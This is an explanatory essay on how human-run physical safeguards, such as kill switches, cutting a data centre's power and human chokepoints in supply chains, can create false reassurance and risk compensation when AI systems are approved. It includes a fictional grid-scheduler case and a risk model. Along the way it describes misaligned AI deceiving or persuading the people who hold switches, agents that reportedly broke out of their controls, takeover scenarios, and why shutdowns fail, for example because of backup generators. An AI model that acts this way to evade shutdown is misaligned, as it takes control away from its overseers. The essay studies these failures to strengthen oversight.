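# Risk compensation and false reassurance when AI safety relies on human-run infrastructure

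## What human-run physical safeguards are and how a safeguard can change behaviour

A human-run physical safeguard is an arrangement that leaves some physical work to people, so that an artificial intelligence (AI) system cannot keep running, or cannot act on the physical world, without their cooperation. The work ranges from staffing a chip factory to throwing a switch. Most of these arrangements are unplanned and exist because machines cannot yet do the work well or cheaply. Some writers and policy researchers want to deliberately keep people doing part of this work, as protection against an AI system that stops doing what its developers want. Anyone who has to approve a system with such a safeguard must decide how much the protection should count, and ask whether counting it will lead them to accept a system they would otherwise have refused.

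### What AI still needs people for

AI models depend on heavy industry. A large data centre draws tens to hundreds of megawatts, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), and it also needs cooling, water, optical network links and a grid connection that can cope with sudden swings in demand. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, notes that the power stations, buildings and chips wear out, so people have to keep repairing them and eventually replace them. Growth also requires new chips, with a supply chain that starts at a mine for high-purity quartz, runs through silicon wafers and the lithography machines that etch circuits onto them, and ends in a new building with a new source of power.

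Much of this work is scattered around the world, and much of the knowledge behind it is in people's heads. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, points to jobs like climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable, or moving through crawl spaces to connect it. If AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, even if a robot does 99 percent of the job. Lee thinks that if every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep one particular machine from failing. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and would like somebody to do the count. The two disagree widely about how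 soon robots could take over the whole supply chain.

A physical chokepoint is a physical task that an AI system needs done and that only people can do or allow. Chokepoints differ greatly in how fast they work. If every chip factory closed tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would keep running. If technicians stopped replacing failed servers, computing capacity would fall slowly. People who need to stop a dangerous system within hours can do little except cut its power, which is one reason manual switching gets so much attention.

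Manual switching happens at substations, the fenced yards of transformers and switches where power lines meet. Operators of modern grids can open and close many of these switches from a control room over a digital network, but an engineer still drives out to do it by hand on older or deliberately simpler grids. Manual switching proved valuable in Ukraine in 2015, after attackers got into the grid's digital controls and cut power to more than 225,000 people. Fairley's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* describes how the grid operator sent engineers to the substations to work the switches by hand, restoring power to most of the affected regions within six hours.

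### The proposal to keep people at the chokepoints

The most developed version of the idea comes from grid-security specialists worried about hackers. Two months before the Ukrainian blackout, Michael Assante, Andrew Bochman and Tim Roxey called for isolating the most critical grid equipment from digital control networks. Their work helped inspire a bill in the US Senate. The Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Risch Reintroduce Legislation to Protect Energy Grid from Cyber-Attacks* (2017) describes the aim as replacing some automated systems with low-tech substitutes, such as manual procedures, so that an attacker would have to touch the equipment. The bill set up a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories and a working group to judge the results, but did not require anyone to return to hand-operated switches. Fairley lists full-time manual control of some equipment among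 the options under study.

That argument was not about AI, but some of its logic still applies. Software cannot turn a handle, whether a foreign intelligence service or a misbehaving AI system is giving the commands. The weakness is that an AI system might persuade, pay or deceive the person holding the handle. A reader raised this objection in a comment on an article in Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, arguing that it is risky to treat humans as an "air gap" (a physical break between a computer and everything it might attack) because large numbers of people already act on false beliefs that others have fed them.

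Lee himself proposes that people keep control of the physical world, as another reader summarised it. That reader complained that this would give up a great deal of productivity. A third wanted to ban robots with human-level dexterity so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Somebody replied that a milder rule would be enough, under which an on-site operator could control up to ten repair robots and nobody could control them from the internet. The advocate of the ban reasonably answered that an inspector can spot dexterous hands much more easily than a hidden wireless connection.

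Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, give a more cautious version for the research organisation RAND. They fear that an adversary or a misaligned AI could take over millions of general-purpose robots through a software update. They want human monitoring at crucial points in each hazardous operation, a preference for specialised robots over general ones, and a ban on robots at exceptionally critical sites such as military command centres. They also suggest that governments could ban fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, where the benefits do not justify the risk. They reject broad bans and concede that few if any of the comprehensive restrictions come without an economic cost. They also worry that if robots take over repair work, the trained people who could restore services after an attack may be hard to find.

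In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, the RAND paper's lead author, says his team concluded that an AI system could cause human extinction only if it had four things: that objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide its actions, and the capacity to carry on without human support. An AI system that still depended on people would lack the last of these. Cotra similarly reasons that AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would also destroy themselves. But she thinks it plausible that AI could take over the world, and keep control of it, while people still did key physical tasks. The argument that dependence protects people is therefore strong for extinction but much weaker for less severe outcomes, which are what most approvals concern.

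AI systems depend on infrastructure that people run, but hospitals, banks and utilities can also come to depend on an AI system. Switching it off then harms them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but have no workable alternative to running it. Independent fallback systems, rehearsed handovers and staff who retain the old skills all reduce the harm from stopping.

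### Where a chokepoint sits among other safeguards

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend; a misaligned system pursues others. Containment, also called boxing, means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever its goals. A physical chokepoint is a form of containment. For example, the crew at a substation can cut the power without knowing the system's goals. This is much of the appeal of a chokepoint, because nobody has a fully reliable way to check those goals.

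A rule that the system must ask permission works differently from a crew with a switch. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman proposes that an AI should get human approval before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks rather than just click "okay", and the AI might have to teach them the background and even quiz them. Such a rule could produce much better decisions than the crew would, but it works only if the system asks, or if something else stops the system when it doesn't.

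A kill switch is any arrangement for stopping a running AI system quickly, from revoking its accounts to cutting its power. People tend to treat cutting the power as the last line of defence, expecting it to work when every earlier safeguard has failed. But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US authorities could not currently do it both quickly and lawfully.

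Defence in depth means using several safeguards, each meant to work if the others fail. If testing misses one dangerous fault in ten, and the crew fails to stop one in ten of those, then one dangerous fault in a hundred does harm. If a developer drops the testing because the crew is there, one in ten does harm, even though the crew and its switches have not changed.

### Two ways a safeguard can mislead

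Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard makes an activity safer or makes it seem safer. A driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. He may do this even if he judges the brakes correctly, because he is willing to give up some of the extra safety to get home sooner.

False reassurance means believing that a safeguard protects more than it does. Someone can hold this false belief without ever changing their behaviour.

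An example with made-up numbers shows the difference between the two. A laboratory tests an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The agent malfunctions dangerously ten times in every 1,000 test runs, and without a safeguard all ten malfunctions cause harm. The laboratory then gives a technician a switch that cuts the power to the servers.

| Situation | Dangerous malfunctions per 1,000 runs | Share the switch really stops | Harmful outcomes | Harmful outcomes the laboratory expects |
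|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | 10 | none | 10 | 10 |
| Switch works, behaviour unchanged | 10 | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| Risk compensation alone | 20 | 80% | 4 | 4 |
| False reassurance alone | 10 | 40% | 6 | 2 |
| Both together | 20 | 40% | 12 | 4 |

With risk compensation alone, the laboratory knows what the switch can do and runs bolder tests, which double the malfunctions and raise harmful outcomes from two to four. The switch had prevented eight harmful outcomes and the bolder tests added two back, so the offset, the share of a safeguard's benefit lost because people take more risk, is a quarter. That may be a sensible trade if the bolder tests are useful.

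With false reassurance alone, a backup battery that everyone forgot keeps half the servers running, so the switch stops only 40 percent of malfunctions. The risk is three times what the laboratory's staff believe, but still lower than it was with no switch.

The switch prevents four harmful outcomes, but the bolder tests add six, an offset of 150 percent. The laboratory ends up with twelve harmful outcomes, more than it had before anyone installed the switch. People choose how much risk to add based on how strong they believe a safeguard is, while the harm depends on how strong it actually is.

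The remedies differ too. A good test of the switch would have revealed the battery fault and ended the false reassurance, but no test would stop the laboratory from choosing bolder experiments, because that choice is not based on a mistake.

Moral hazard is a separate problem that arises when someone takes more risk because somebody else will bear the loss, as when a tenant with full insurance stops locking the door. The driver with better brakes risks his own life, so his behaviour is risk compensation without moral hazard. An AI developer will often show both, since it collects the revenue from a riskier system while the public bears much of the damage. Making the developer pay for that damage would reduce the moral hazard but do much less to reduce false reassurance, because a company that wrongly believes its kill switch works doesn't expect to pay.

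Risk compensation can be written into an approval. Keeping crews at a chokepoint costs money, so a company that pays for them has good reason to ask for a safety credit in return. A safety credit is the amount by which an approval relaxes other requirements because a given safeguard exists.

### An invented case: the grid scheduler

The following case is fictional, including the company, the region and every figure.

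A company asks a regulator to let an AI agent schedule the power grid for a region of four million people. Scheduling means deciding, a day ahead and then every few minutes, which power stations run and at what output, and which lines can go out of service for repair. Human schedulers do this now. The agent would send instructions directly to the power stations, but it would not control the region's 160 substations, where crews would still operate the switches by hand. The agent runs in a single data centre, which draws electricity from the same grid over two lines. Crews can disconnect both lines at a nearby substation, which the company estimates would take 45 minutes.

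The company argues that the risk is acceptable because people keep final control. If the agent were misaligned or faulty, it could issue bad schedules only until somebody noticed. A crew would then cut power to the data centre, and human schedulers would take over. The application cites Ukraine as a precedent, but this supports only part of the company's argument, because the Ukrainian crews were restoring power to customers and did not have to shut down a data centre.

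In return for keeping the switches manual, the company asks the regulator to relax five requirements:

1. Alignment testing before launch would last six weeks instead of six months.
2. The trial period, in which the agent only proposes schedules and people decide, would last two months instead of twelve.
3. Human schedulers would no longer have to approve each instruction that changes a power station's output by more than 100 megawatts.
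4. Staff would spot-check one instruction in fifty, in place of an independent monitoring system that reads all of them.
5. The company could replace the AI model inside the agent without applying for a new approval.

According to the annexes, the data centre has diesel generators and fuel for 48 hours, and the substation crews get their daily work orders from software that uses the agent's schedule as input. The company plans to move the human schedulers to other jobs after the first year. Its contract caps its liability for a blackout at one year's fees, so local residents would bear most of the loss.

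## Checking what the safeguard would stop today

The company in the grid case relies on the popular argument that people could always pull the plug. The argument appears in an article in the magazine of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, as "Cut the power, and it stops." This is plainly true of a single computer with a single cable, but an approval needs to specify which people would cut the power, where they would cut it, and what would make them do it.

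A testable version of the claim has five parts: the event that triggers the response, the people who act, what they do, how long they take, and the authority they act under. It could read, "If the agent sends a power station an instruction outside its approved limits, the duty manager at the data centre will disconnect the grid supply and lock out the generators within ten minutes of a call from the control room, as the operating contract requires." Unlike the original claim, a reviewer can check this one with a drill, which might show that it is false because, for example, the duty manager has no key to the generator room.

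The triggering event is probably the hardest part to define. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told the journalist Peter Hall that people would have to decide when to use the kill switch, possibly before they had all the information. Hall also quotes Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, who thinks that companies without the right policies in place "have no prayer". If staff wait until an emergency has begun to debate what counts as one, they could easily spend longer on the debate than the shutdown itself would take.

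They may also not want to act. Vermeer told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", since you just unplug a cable, but that there are still incentives not to use it, because a shutdown would hurt competitiveness and disrupt operations. He thought a global cut-off would be almost impossible.

### Which switch, and who controls it

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts possible interventions by level, from chips and buildings up to software and communication links. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the organisations with the technical ability to carry out a shutdown there. An intervention owner may not be the company that developed the AI system, or even the one that owns the equipment.

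Each level also has narrow and broad options. Somebody could block one network address or sever the connections between many, and could disconnect one chip in a data centre or the whole building. Broader actions tend to do more collateral damage, so Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to ask which action would halt the incident with the least disruption, who controls it, how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Refineries and chemical plants already have automatic systems that halt a process under hazardous conditions, but there the owner, the equipment and the hazard are all in one place.

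Colgan and colleagues arrange the options in six steps, ending with the least precise and most costly. The table lists the legal, institutional and electrical obstacles at each step. A deployer is a firm that puts a model to use, and a colocation operator rents data-centre space to several firms.

| Rung | Action | Who would have to act | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect the problem | Developer, deployer | Nobody is watching carefully enough |
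| 2 | Disconnect the system from the network voluntarily, or revoke its accounts | Developer, cloud provider | Nobody has a complete list of the accounts |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | The model is running on hardware the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling or unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | Many private firms must cooperate, and the legal powers are ill-suited, untested or both |
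| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the hardware is outside US jurisdiction |

Cutting the grid supply matters only if everything before it has failed. Colgan and colleagues warn that these failures are not independent, which makes a long list of safeguards look better than it is. If each of the first five rungs failed one time in ten (a made-up figure) and the failures were independent, all five would fail together once in 100,000 incidents. But the developer is involved in the first three. If those three always failed together because of a single management decision, such as one to protect a product launch, all five would fail once in 1,000 incidents, a hundred times as often.

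Developers are working on the safeguards that would be used before a crew is sent to a substation. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI overhauled its response system after AI agents broke out of their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". If these work, they should be much faster than sending a crew. The crew would then handle only the cases in which the software had already failed, which are likely to be the difficult ones.

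### What happens when the grid supply stops

Engineers design data centres to survive a power cut. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia's dense cluster of data centres has had at least three large episodes since 2024 in which centres switched from the grid to their own power. The grid authorities have described in detail how this happens.

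On the evening of July 10, 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, causing six voltage dips within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that the data centres' own controls had moved them onto backup power and that no utility equipment had disconnected them.

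When the voltage drops, batteries immediately take over and power the computers long enough for a generator to start. Some sites instead use a spinning flywheel, whose momentum supplies power while a diesel engine starts. Some controls also count disturbances. After typically three within a minute, they move the site to backup power and keep it there until someone manually switches it back. NERC attributes most of the lost demand in 2024 to this counting. About 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

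A larger episode followed on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took another line out of service. About 3,800 megawatts of data centres switched to their own generators in two waves. The first wave caused voltage swings, which triggered the second. It was the largest event of its kind that PJM, which operates the mid-Atlantic grid, had seen.

A crew that disconnected the power lines to a data centre would presumably trigger the same changeover, because the site's controls respond to the loss of voltage whatever the cause. The computers would keep running until the fuel ran out or somebody on site shut down the generators too. This is a serious problem because the power cut is meant as a last line of defence for when the operator will not or cannot help, and without that help it may take days to work.

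Protecting the grid is a weaker reason for leaving a data centre connected. A sudden loss of demand pushes up frequency and voltage, which can damage equipment. But after the grid lost 3,800 megawatts of demand without warning in the 2026 event, PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. The grid could probably also handle the deliberate disconnection of one data centre. Federal regulators have ordered new standards for large computing loads, and rules on how well data centres must ride out small disturbances should follow in 2027. Those rules are meant to keep the grid stable, so a reviewer should not expect them to make a deliberate power cut more effective.

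Some new data centres will have no grid supply to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a 7.6-gigawatt site that Amazon is developing in West Texas, which will run on its own gas-fired power, and a site of about 2 gigawatts that Microsoft is developing with Chevron 30 miles away. Pomerantz objects because of electricity bills and pollution, but off-grid sites would also leave the utility unable to stop an AI system by cutting its power. Only whoever controls the generators and the gas could do that.

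### Who could lawfully give the order

A shutdown could face a legal obstacle even if the generators were not a problem. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private firms did not act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown would be through the courts, and that cutting grid power is "at best a weak backstop".

The US government can act quickly on electricity when the problem is a shortage. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy issue emergency orders. According to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), the grid operator PJM asked for such an order on May 17, 2026 and got it the next day. Another order that summer took three days. But both orders let PJM call on backup generators, in the first case explicitly those at data centres, so that the grid would have enough power for everyone else. A shutdown would require officials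 to turn those generators off.

Officials might be able to stretch the same law to cover a dangerous AI system, since they have stretched it before. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. Still, a reviewer should give little weight to a legal theory that officials would be trying for the first time during an incident.

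Texas has come closer to the power a regulator would need. A 2025 law allows data centres to be cut off in a grid emergency, and The Spokesman-Review reported that state regulators would then work out when and how. Legislators were thinking of the 2021 winter storm, in which more than 200 Texans died after losing electricity, so the trigger is a power shortage, not what the computers are doing. DW reported that a proposed federal bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. But Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals deal with who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

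### The case in which a power cut would help

The power cut could still be useful. In a minor incident, the developer would normally switch the system off, and in a national catastrophe, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most wanted between these extremes, when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that people can identify and no developer can shut the software down.

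In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model from a developer, adapts it for commercial cybersecurity work and runs it on rented machines in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks the system gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the adapted system or the hardware it runs on, so the developer cannot shut it down. The data centre has an address and an electricity supply, so cutting the power is at least possible, though other tenants might lose power too.

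The example depends on the system staying on hardware that officials can find, which is difficult because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have produced it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates catastrophes in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, and argues that the latter call for investment in resilience now. A power cut applies to the first kind, because it assumes there is still something to disconnect. A reviewer can reasonably give it some weight in those cases, but should not count it as protection against the worst outcomes, even though applicants are likely to describe it that way.

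### Why the safeguard weakens with time

Cutting the power can work within hours, at least in principle. AI systems also need people to repair and replace their hardware, but this slower protection will last only until machines can do that work themselves. Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that it has enough machinery to maintain and expand itself without human labour. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, has a median forecast of fifty years, and sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

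Lee's pessimism comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the conversation, he visited a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunch at George Mason University, and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere, even though he thinks their hardware needed no major breakthrough. Humanoid robots are much harder, partly because the human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. He is just as worried about durability, because nobody can make money from a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. He expects that even after somebody builds a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, producing affordable ones by the hundred million will take another ten to twenty years.

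Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, and brains are what AI companies are improving fastest. She also expects a financial incentive to automate, because AI companies already want more chips than the factories can make, and a firm that automated chip production could sell many more. When Lee objects that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in workers' heads, she answers that AI systems could train on those workers' tasks or learn them by trial and error. She also takes seriously the possibility that very capable AI would skip humanoid robots and invent a tiny, partly biological machine that copies itself. This is her most speculative argument, and Lee doubts that such discoveries would come quickly.

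The part of the debate about a milestone weaker than full self-sufficiency is more useful for an approval that lasts a few years. Cotra asked Lee to imagine a thousand people keeping AI systems running by doing unskilled work, wearing cameras on their heads and taking directions from the AI through earpieces. Lee agreed that something like this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people and hoped they would refuse.

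Whether refusal would achieve anything depends on how easily the worker could be replaced. A chip engineer who walks out takes years of experience with them, but almost anyone could replace a worker who follows instructions from an earpiece. It also depends on how many people AI needs. Cotra points out that once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group who were coerced, or who chose to help, could be enough. The safeguard could therefore lose most of its value while people were still doing much of the manual work, and a reviewer who checked only whether the work still needed people would miss the loss.

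*The Industrial Explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes three stages, starting with a similar arrangement. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, perhaps through phones that record what they do and advise them in real time. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold. This stage needs better AI but not better robots, so it will probably come before the second, in which robot factories run without people and build more robots. The third stage is nanotechnology, with very small machines that can build almost anything physics allows.

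The estimates for the robot stage are rough. US manufacturing produces output worth about half the value of its buildings and machinery each year, so putting all that output into new buildings and machinery would double the stock in about two years. Forethought thinks superhuman management could cut this to a year or less. As a cross-check, it considers a $100,000 humanoid robot that replaces a labourer earning $40,000 a year. If the robot works around the clock and is twice as productive as the average person, it does $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of building new factories extends that to one or two years, and free AI planning might halve it. For comparison, the last doubling of the world's robots took six years.

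Both calculations assume that machines can already do every job involved, which Lee doubts, so they are little help in predicting when the robot stage would begin. But if the estimates are roughly right, the number of people AI depends on could fall a lot while a single approval is still in force. This is one reason to put an expiry date on any safety credit.

In the meantime, a reviewer could look at robots or at human workers. Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their cost and how easily owners can repair them. If robotics advanced rapidly but factories made few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people remained essential, because specialised machines usually need somebody to load and fix them. Cotra would rather see the head count she has called for repeated over time at each step of the supply chain. For an approval, Cotra's count is the better measure because it would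 detect a loss of human workers whether humanoids or specialised machines had replaced them.

### Questions for the company in the grid case

The invented application for the grid scheduler leaves most of the testable claim blank.

| Question | What the company has offered | What the reviewer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| What event triggers a shutdown? | Somebody notices bad schedules | A measurable limit, and a named person who watches for it |
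| Who acts? | Substation crews | Who calls them at night, and how they get orders without software that depends on the agent's schedule |
| What do they do? | Disconnect two power lines | A way to stop the diesel generators as well |
| How fast is it? | 45 minutes, by the company's own estimate | A measured time from the first bad instruction to the last one |
| Under what authority? | Nothing | A written duty to obey a named official, binding on the data centre's operator |
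| Who runs the grid afterwards? | Human schedulers, whom the company will reassign after a year | Enough trained schedulers on every shift for as long as the agent is in service |
| How will anyone know it worked? | Nothing | Confirmation from the power stations that the instructions have stopped |

The generators matter most because they have enough fuel to run the data centre for 48 hours after the crew disconnects the lines. If the agent sends instructions every five minutes, it can send nine rounds while the crew is working and another 576 on generator power, provided the network connection stays up. The reviewer should ask why the company wants to cut the power instead of giving the control room a way to block the agent's instructions to the power stations. Blocking the instructions would be narrower and faster, and it would leave the crews free to deal with any damage the agent had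 already done.

The authority to order a shutdown is easier to secure here than in the cases that worry Colgan and colleagues, because the company wants the regulator's approval. The regulator can refuse it until the company and the data centre's operator have both agreed in writing to shut down on request, without a court order. It can also ask for a drill. On a day when human schedulers are ready to take over, an official calls the control room without warning and times how long it takes until the servers are off and the power stations have stopped receiving instructions. The company's 45 minutes is an estimate of how long a crew would need to move the data centre from grid power to diesel, not of how long a shutdown would take.

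## Calculating how much added risk cancels the benefit

Suppose p is the chance that an AI system will need stopping, and f is the chance that the safeguard then fails. The safeguard lowers the chance of harm from p to p × f, so its benefit is gone once extra risk-taking has raised p by a factor of 1/f. For a switch that fails one time in ten, that takes a tenfold rise in p, but if the switch fails half the time, a doubling is enough.

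Smaller increases cancel part of the benefit. If the chance of needing the safeguard rises by a factor of m, the offset, or share of the benefit cancelled, is (m − 1) × f ÷ (1 − f). For example, if there is a 0.1 percent chance of needing a switch that fails 30 percent of the time (f = 0.3), the switch cuts the risk of harm from 0.1 percent to 0.03 percent. If the developer then doubles the chance of needing it, the risk rises to 0.06 percent, an offset of 43 percent. That is still lower than the risk without the switch.

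### When the decision-maker has the failure rate wrong

Now suppose an official believes this switch fails 1 percent of the time, when it really fails 30 percent of the time. She thinks it has cut the risk from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent. Because she was content with 0.1 percent, she is willing to approve a more useful and more dangerous system until her estimate of the risk returns to that level. This happens when the chance of needing the switch reaches 10 percent, since 10 percent × 0.01 = 0.1 percent. The true risk is then 10 percent × 0.3, or 3 percent, which is thirty times the original risk, though she believes it is unchanged.

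| Situation | Chance of needing the switch | Risk the official believes in | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Switch added, nothing else changes | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| Real benefit cancelled | 0.33% | 0.0033% | 0.1% |
| She gives up half the benefit she believes in | 5.05% | 0.0505% | 1.5% |
| She gives up all of it | 10% | 0.1% | 3% |

The factor of thirty is the true failure rate divided by the believed one, so it doesn't depend on the starting risk. If she gives up only half the benefit she believes in, the true risk is still fifteen times what it was with no switch. Giving up about 2.4 percent of that believed benefit is enough to cancel all of the real benefit. An applicant could therefore sincerely claim to be keeping nearly all of a safeguard's benefit when none is left.

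These calculations assume a fixed failure rate, which is a favorable assumption for the safeguard. A developer usually takes on more risk by running a more capable system or giving it more freedom, and such a system may also be better at deceiving the crew or copying itself to other hardware. If the failure rate rises from 30 to 60 percent as the system improves, the break-even factor falls from 3.3 to 1.7.

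The company in the grid case wants the regulator to relax five requirements in return for its manual switches. If the crews would fail half the time, the benefit is gone once the five changes together double the chance of needing a crew, which happens if each raises it by 15 percent. But the data centre has generators, so the planned power cut would probably fail far more often. If it fails 90 percent of the time, an 11 percent rise cancels the benefit, or little more than 2 percent for each change. Nobody can estimate the effect of cutting alignment testing from six months to six weeks that precisely, so a switch this weak can't justify any of the five changes.

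### How much risk a developer would choose to add

People may stop well short of the break-even factor or go far past it. In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell works out what a single developer would do if it understood the risks correctly and cared only about its own payoff.

In the model, S is the amount of safety work and C is how capable the AI is, or how widely the developer deploys it. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe, which Trammell calls survival, is e^(−C/S), so it falls with more capability and rises with more safety work. The developer's payoff is zero if there is a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, where k is how much more the developer values a world without the AI than a world after the catastrophe.

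The developer picks the C that maximizes e^(−C/S) × (C + k). Per unit of C, a small increase raises the payoff by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/S. The developer should stop when these are equal, at C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, the developer does best to build nothing, and survival is certain. Otherwise, substituting the chosen C gives a survival probability of e^(−(1 − k/S)), which falls as S rises whenever k is positive.

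The table works this out for k = 1.

| True safety, S | Safety the developer believes in | Cap on capability | Capability chosen, C | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | none | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 4 | none | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 8 | none | 7 | 42% |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 4 | none | 3 | 22% |

Doubling safety from 2 to 4 would have raised survival from 61 to 78 percent if the developer had left capability at 1. Instead, the developer triples capability and survival falls to 47 percent, an offset of about 178 percent. This choice is rational for the developer, whose expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9 because the extra capability is worth more to it than the drop in survival.

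The developer triples capability when safety doubles because k stays fixed at 1. Doubling safety makes each unit of capability half as dangerous, so the developer wants to double C + k. To raise that total from 2 to 4, it has to raise C from 1 to 3. If k were zero, meaning the developer thought a world without its AI was as bad as a catastrophe, C would exactly double and survival would stay at 37 percent however much safety work anyone did. Safety work raises survival only if k is negative, which would mean the developer preferred a catastrophe to a world without its AI.

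A developer with more to lose is still safer. At S = 4, survival is 47 percent with k = 1 and 37 percent with k = 0. But the developer's caution was protecting people, and safety work gives it a reason to be less cautious. Trammell points out that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and fewer planes would crash than do now.

### Why the result reverses near a cap

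Air travel also shows where the model goes wrong. Once planes were safe enough for ordinary use, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash. Airlines did not respond by flying as recklessly as they could, because they had little to gain from it. Trammell suggests that reckless flying might give passengers slightly cheaper tickets and let them skip the safety video.

The basic model assumes that the developer can gain from capability without limit. If nothing above C = 3 is worth having, or a regulator forbids it, the developer reaches the cap when S = 4. Further safety improvements then no longer lead to more capability, so survival starts to rise. At S = 8 it is 69 percent, compared with 42 percent without the cap. But survival does not return to its original 61 percent until S = 6, three times the safety the developer started with. An improvement from S = 2 to S = 5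 therefore still lowers survival, even though the developer has reached the cap.

The effect is therefore large when fear of an accident keeps people well below the level they would otherwise choose, and small when they are already near it. Trammell gives heroin as an example of the first case. It kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because its dangers put people off. If it were as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular than alcohol and eventually kill more people. He thinks the same distinction helps explain why risk compensation seems stronger in NASCAR racing than in ordinary driving.

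Trammell expects the offset to be partial in most cases, because many activities are already near their cap and people take time to respond. He doesn't conclude that safety work usually backfires, since that would implausibly imply that most safety work in other industries had done harm. After a safety improvement, risk is lower until capabilities or deployment catch up. However, an approval can remove this delay. If the regulator grants a safety credit for the switch, the company gets permission to relax its testing on the same day.

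He also recommends safety work that helps most at lower levels of capability, because it protects people from systems that developers were going to deploy anyway and doesn't make the most dangerous ones more tempting to deploy. A physical chokepoint may be such a safeguard, since cutting the power works best against moderately dangerous systems. It should therefore cause relatively little risk compensation, provided developers know its limits. If they think of it as the last line of defence against their most capable systems, they will be more tempted to deploy the systems it can't stop.

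### When the developer overestimates its safety

In the last row of the table, the true level of safety is 2, but the developer believes it is 4 and chooses the capability that would suit that level. It expects a 47 percent chance of survival, but the actual chance is 22 percent. The row could describe a developer that has installed a kill switch it thinks doubles its safety, when the switch does nothing. If the developer had known the true level of safety, its chance of survival would have been 61 percent, so the switch has cut that chance by almost two thirds.

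In this model, a developer that always believes it has twice the safety it really has will be more reckless at every level of safety. But a real improvement still affects it in the same direction as before, so this error alone doesn't make safety work backfire. The extra damage comes when a particular safeguard adds less safety than the developer thinks. One reader of Trammell's post concluded that where the perceived reduction in risk is much larger than the actual one, it's worth spending time telling people about the gap, and Trammell agreed. A drill that shows a switch is useless is therefore valuable even if nobody repairs the switch.

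### Whether developers have any restraint to relax

The main objection to applying this to AI is that developers aren't holding back. Another reader of the post argued that safety work can cause compensation only if worry about safety is keeping people from doing a lot more, and he did not think this was true of AI. If the industry is already going at full speed and always will be, developers won't offset extra safety by taking more risk. Trammell mostly agreed about the situation in 2024, but he thought it had a good chance of changing. Once developers could build systems that offered enormous benefits along with large risks, fear would hold them back much more, and safety work could then reduce their caution by a larger amount.

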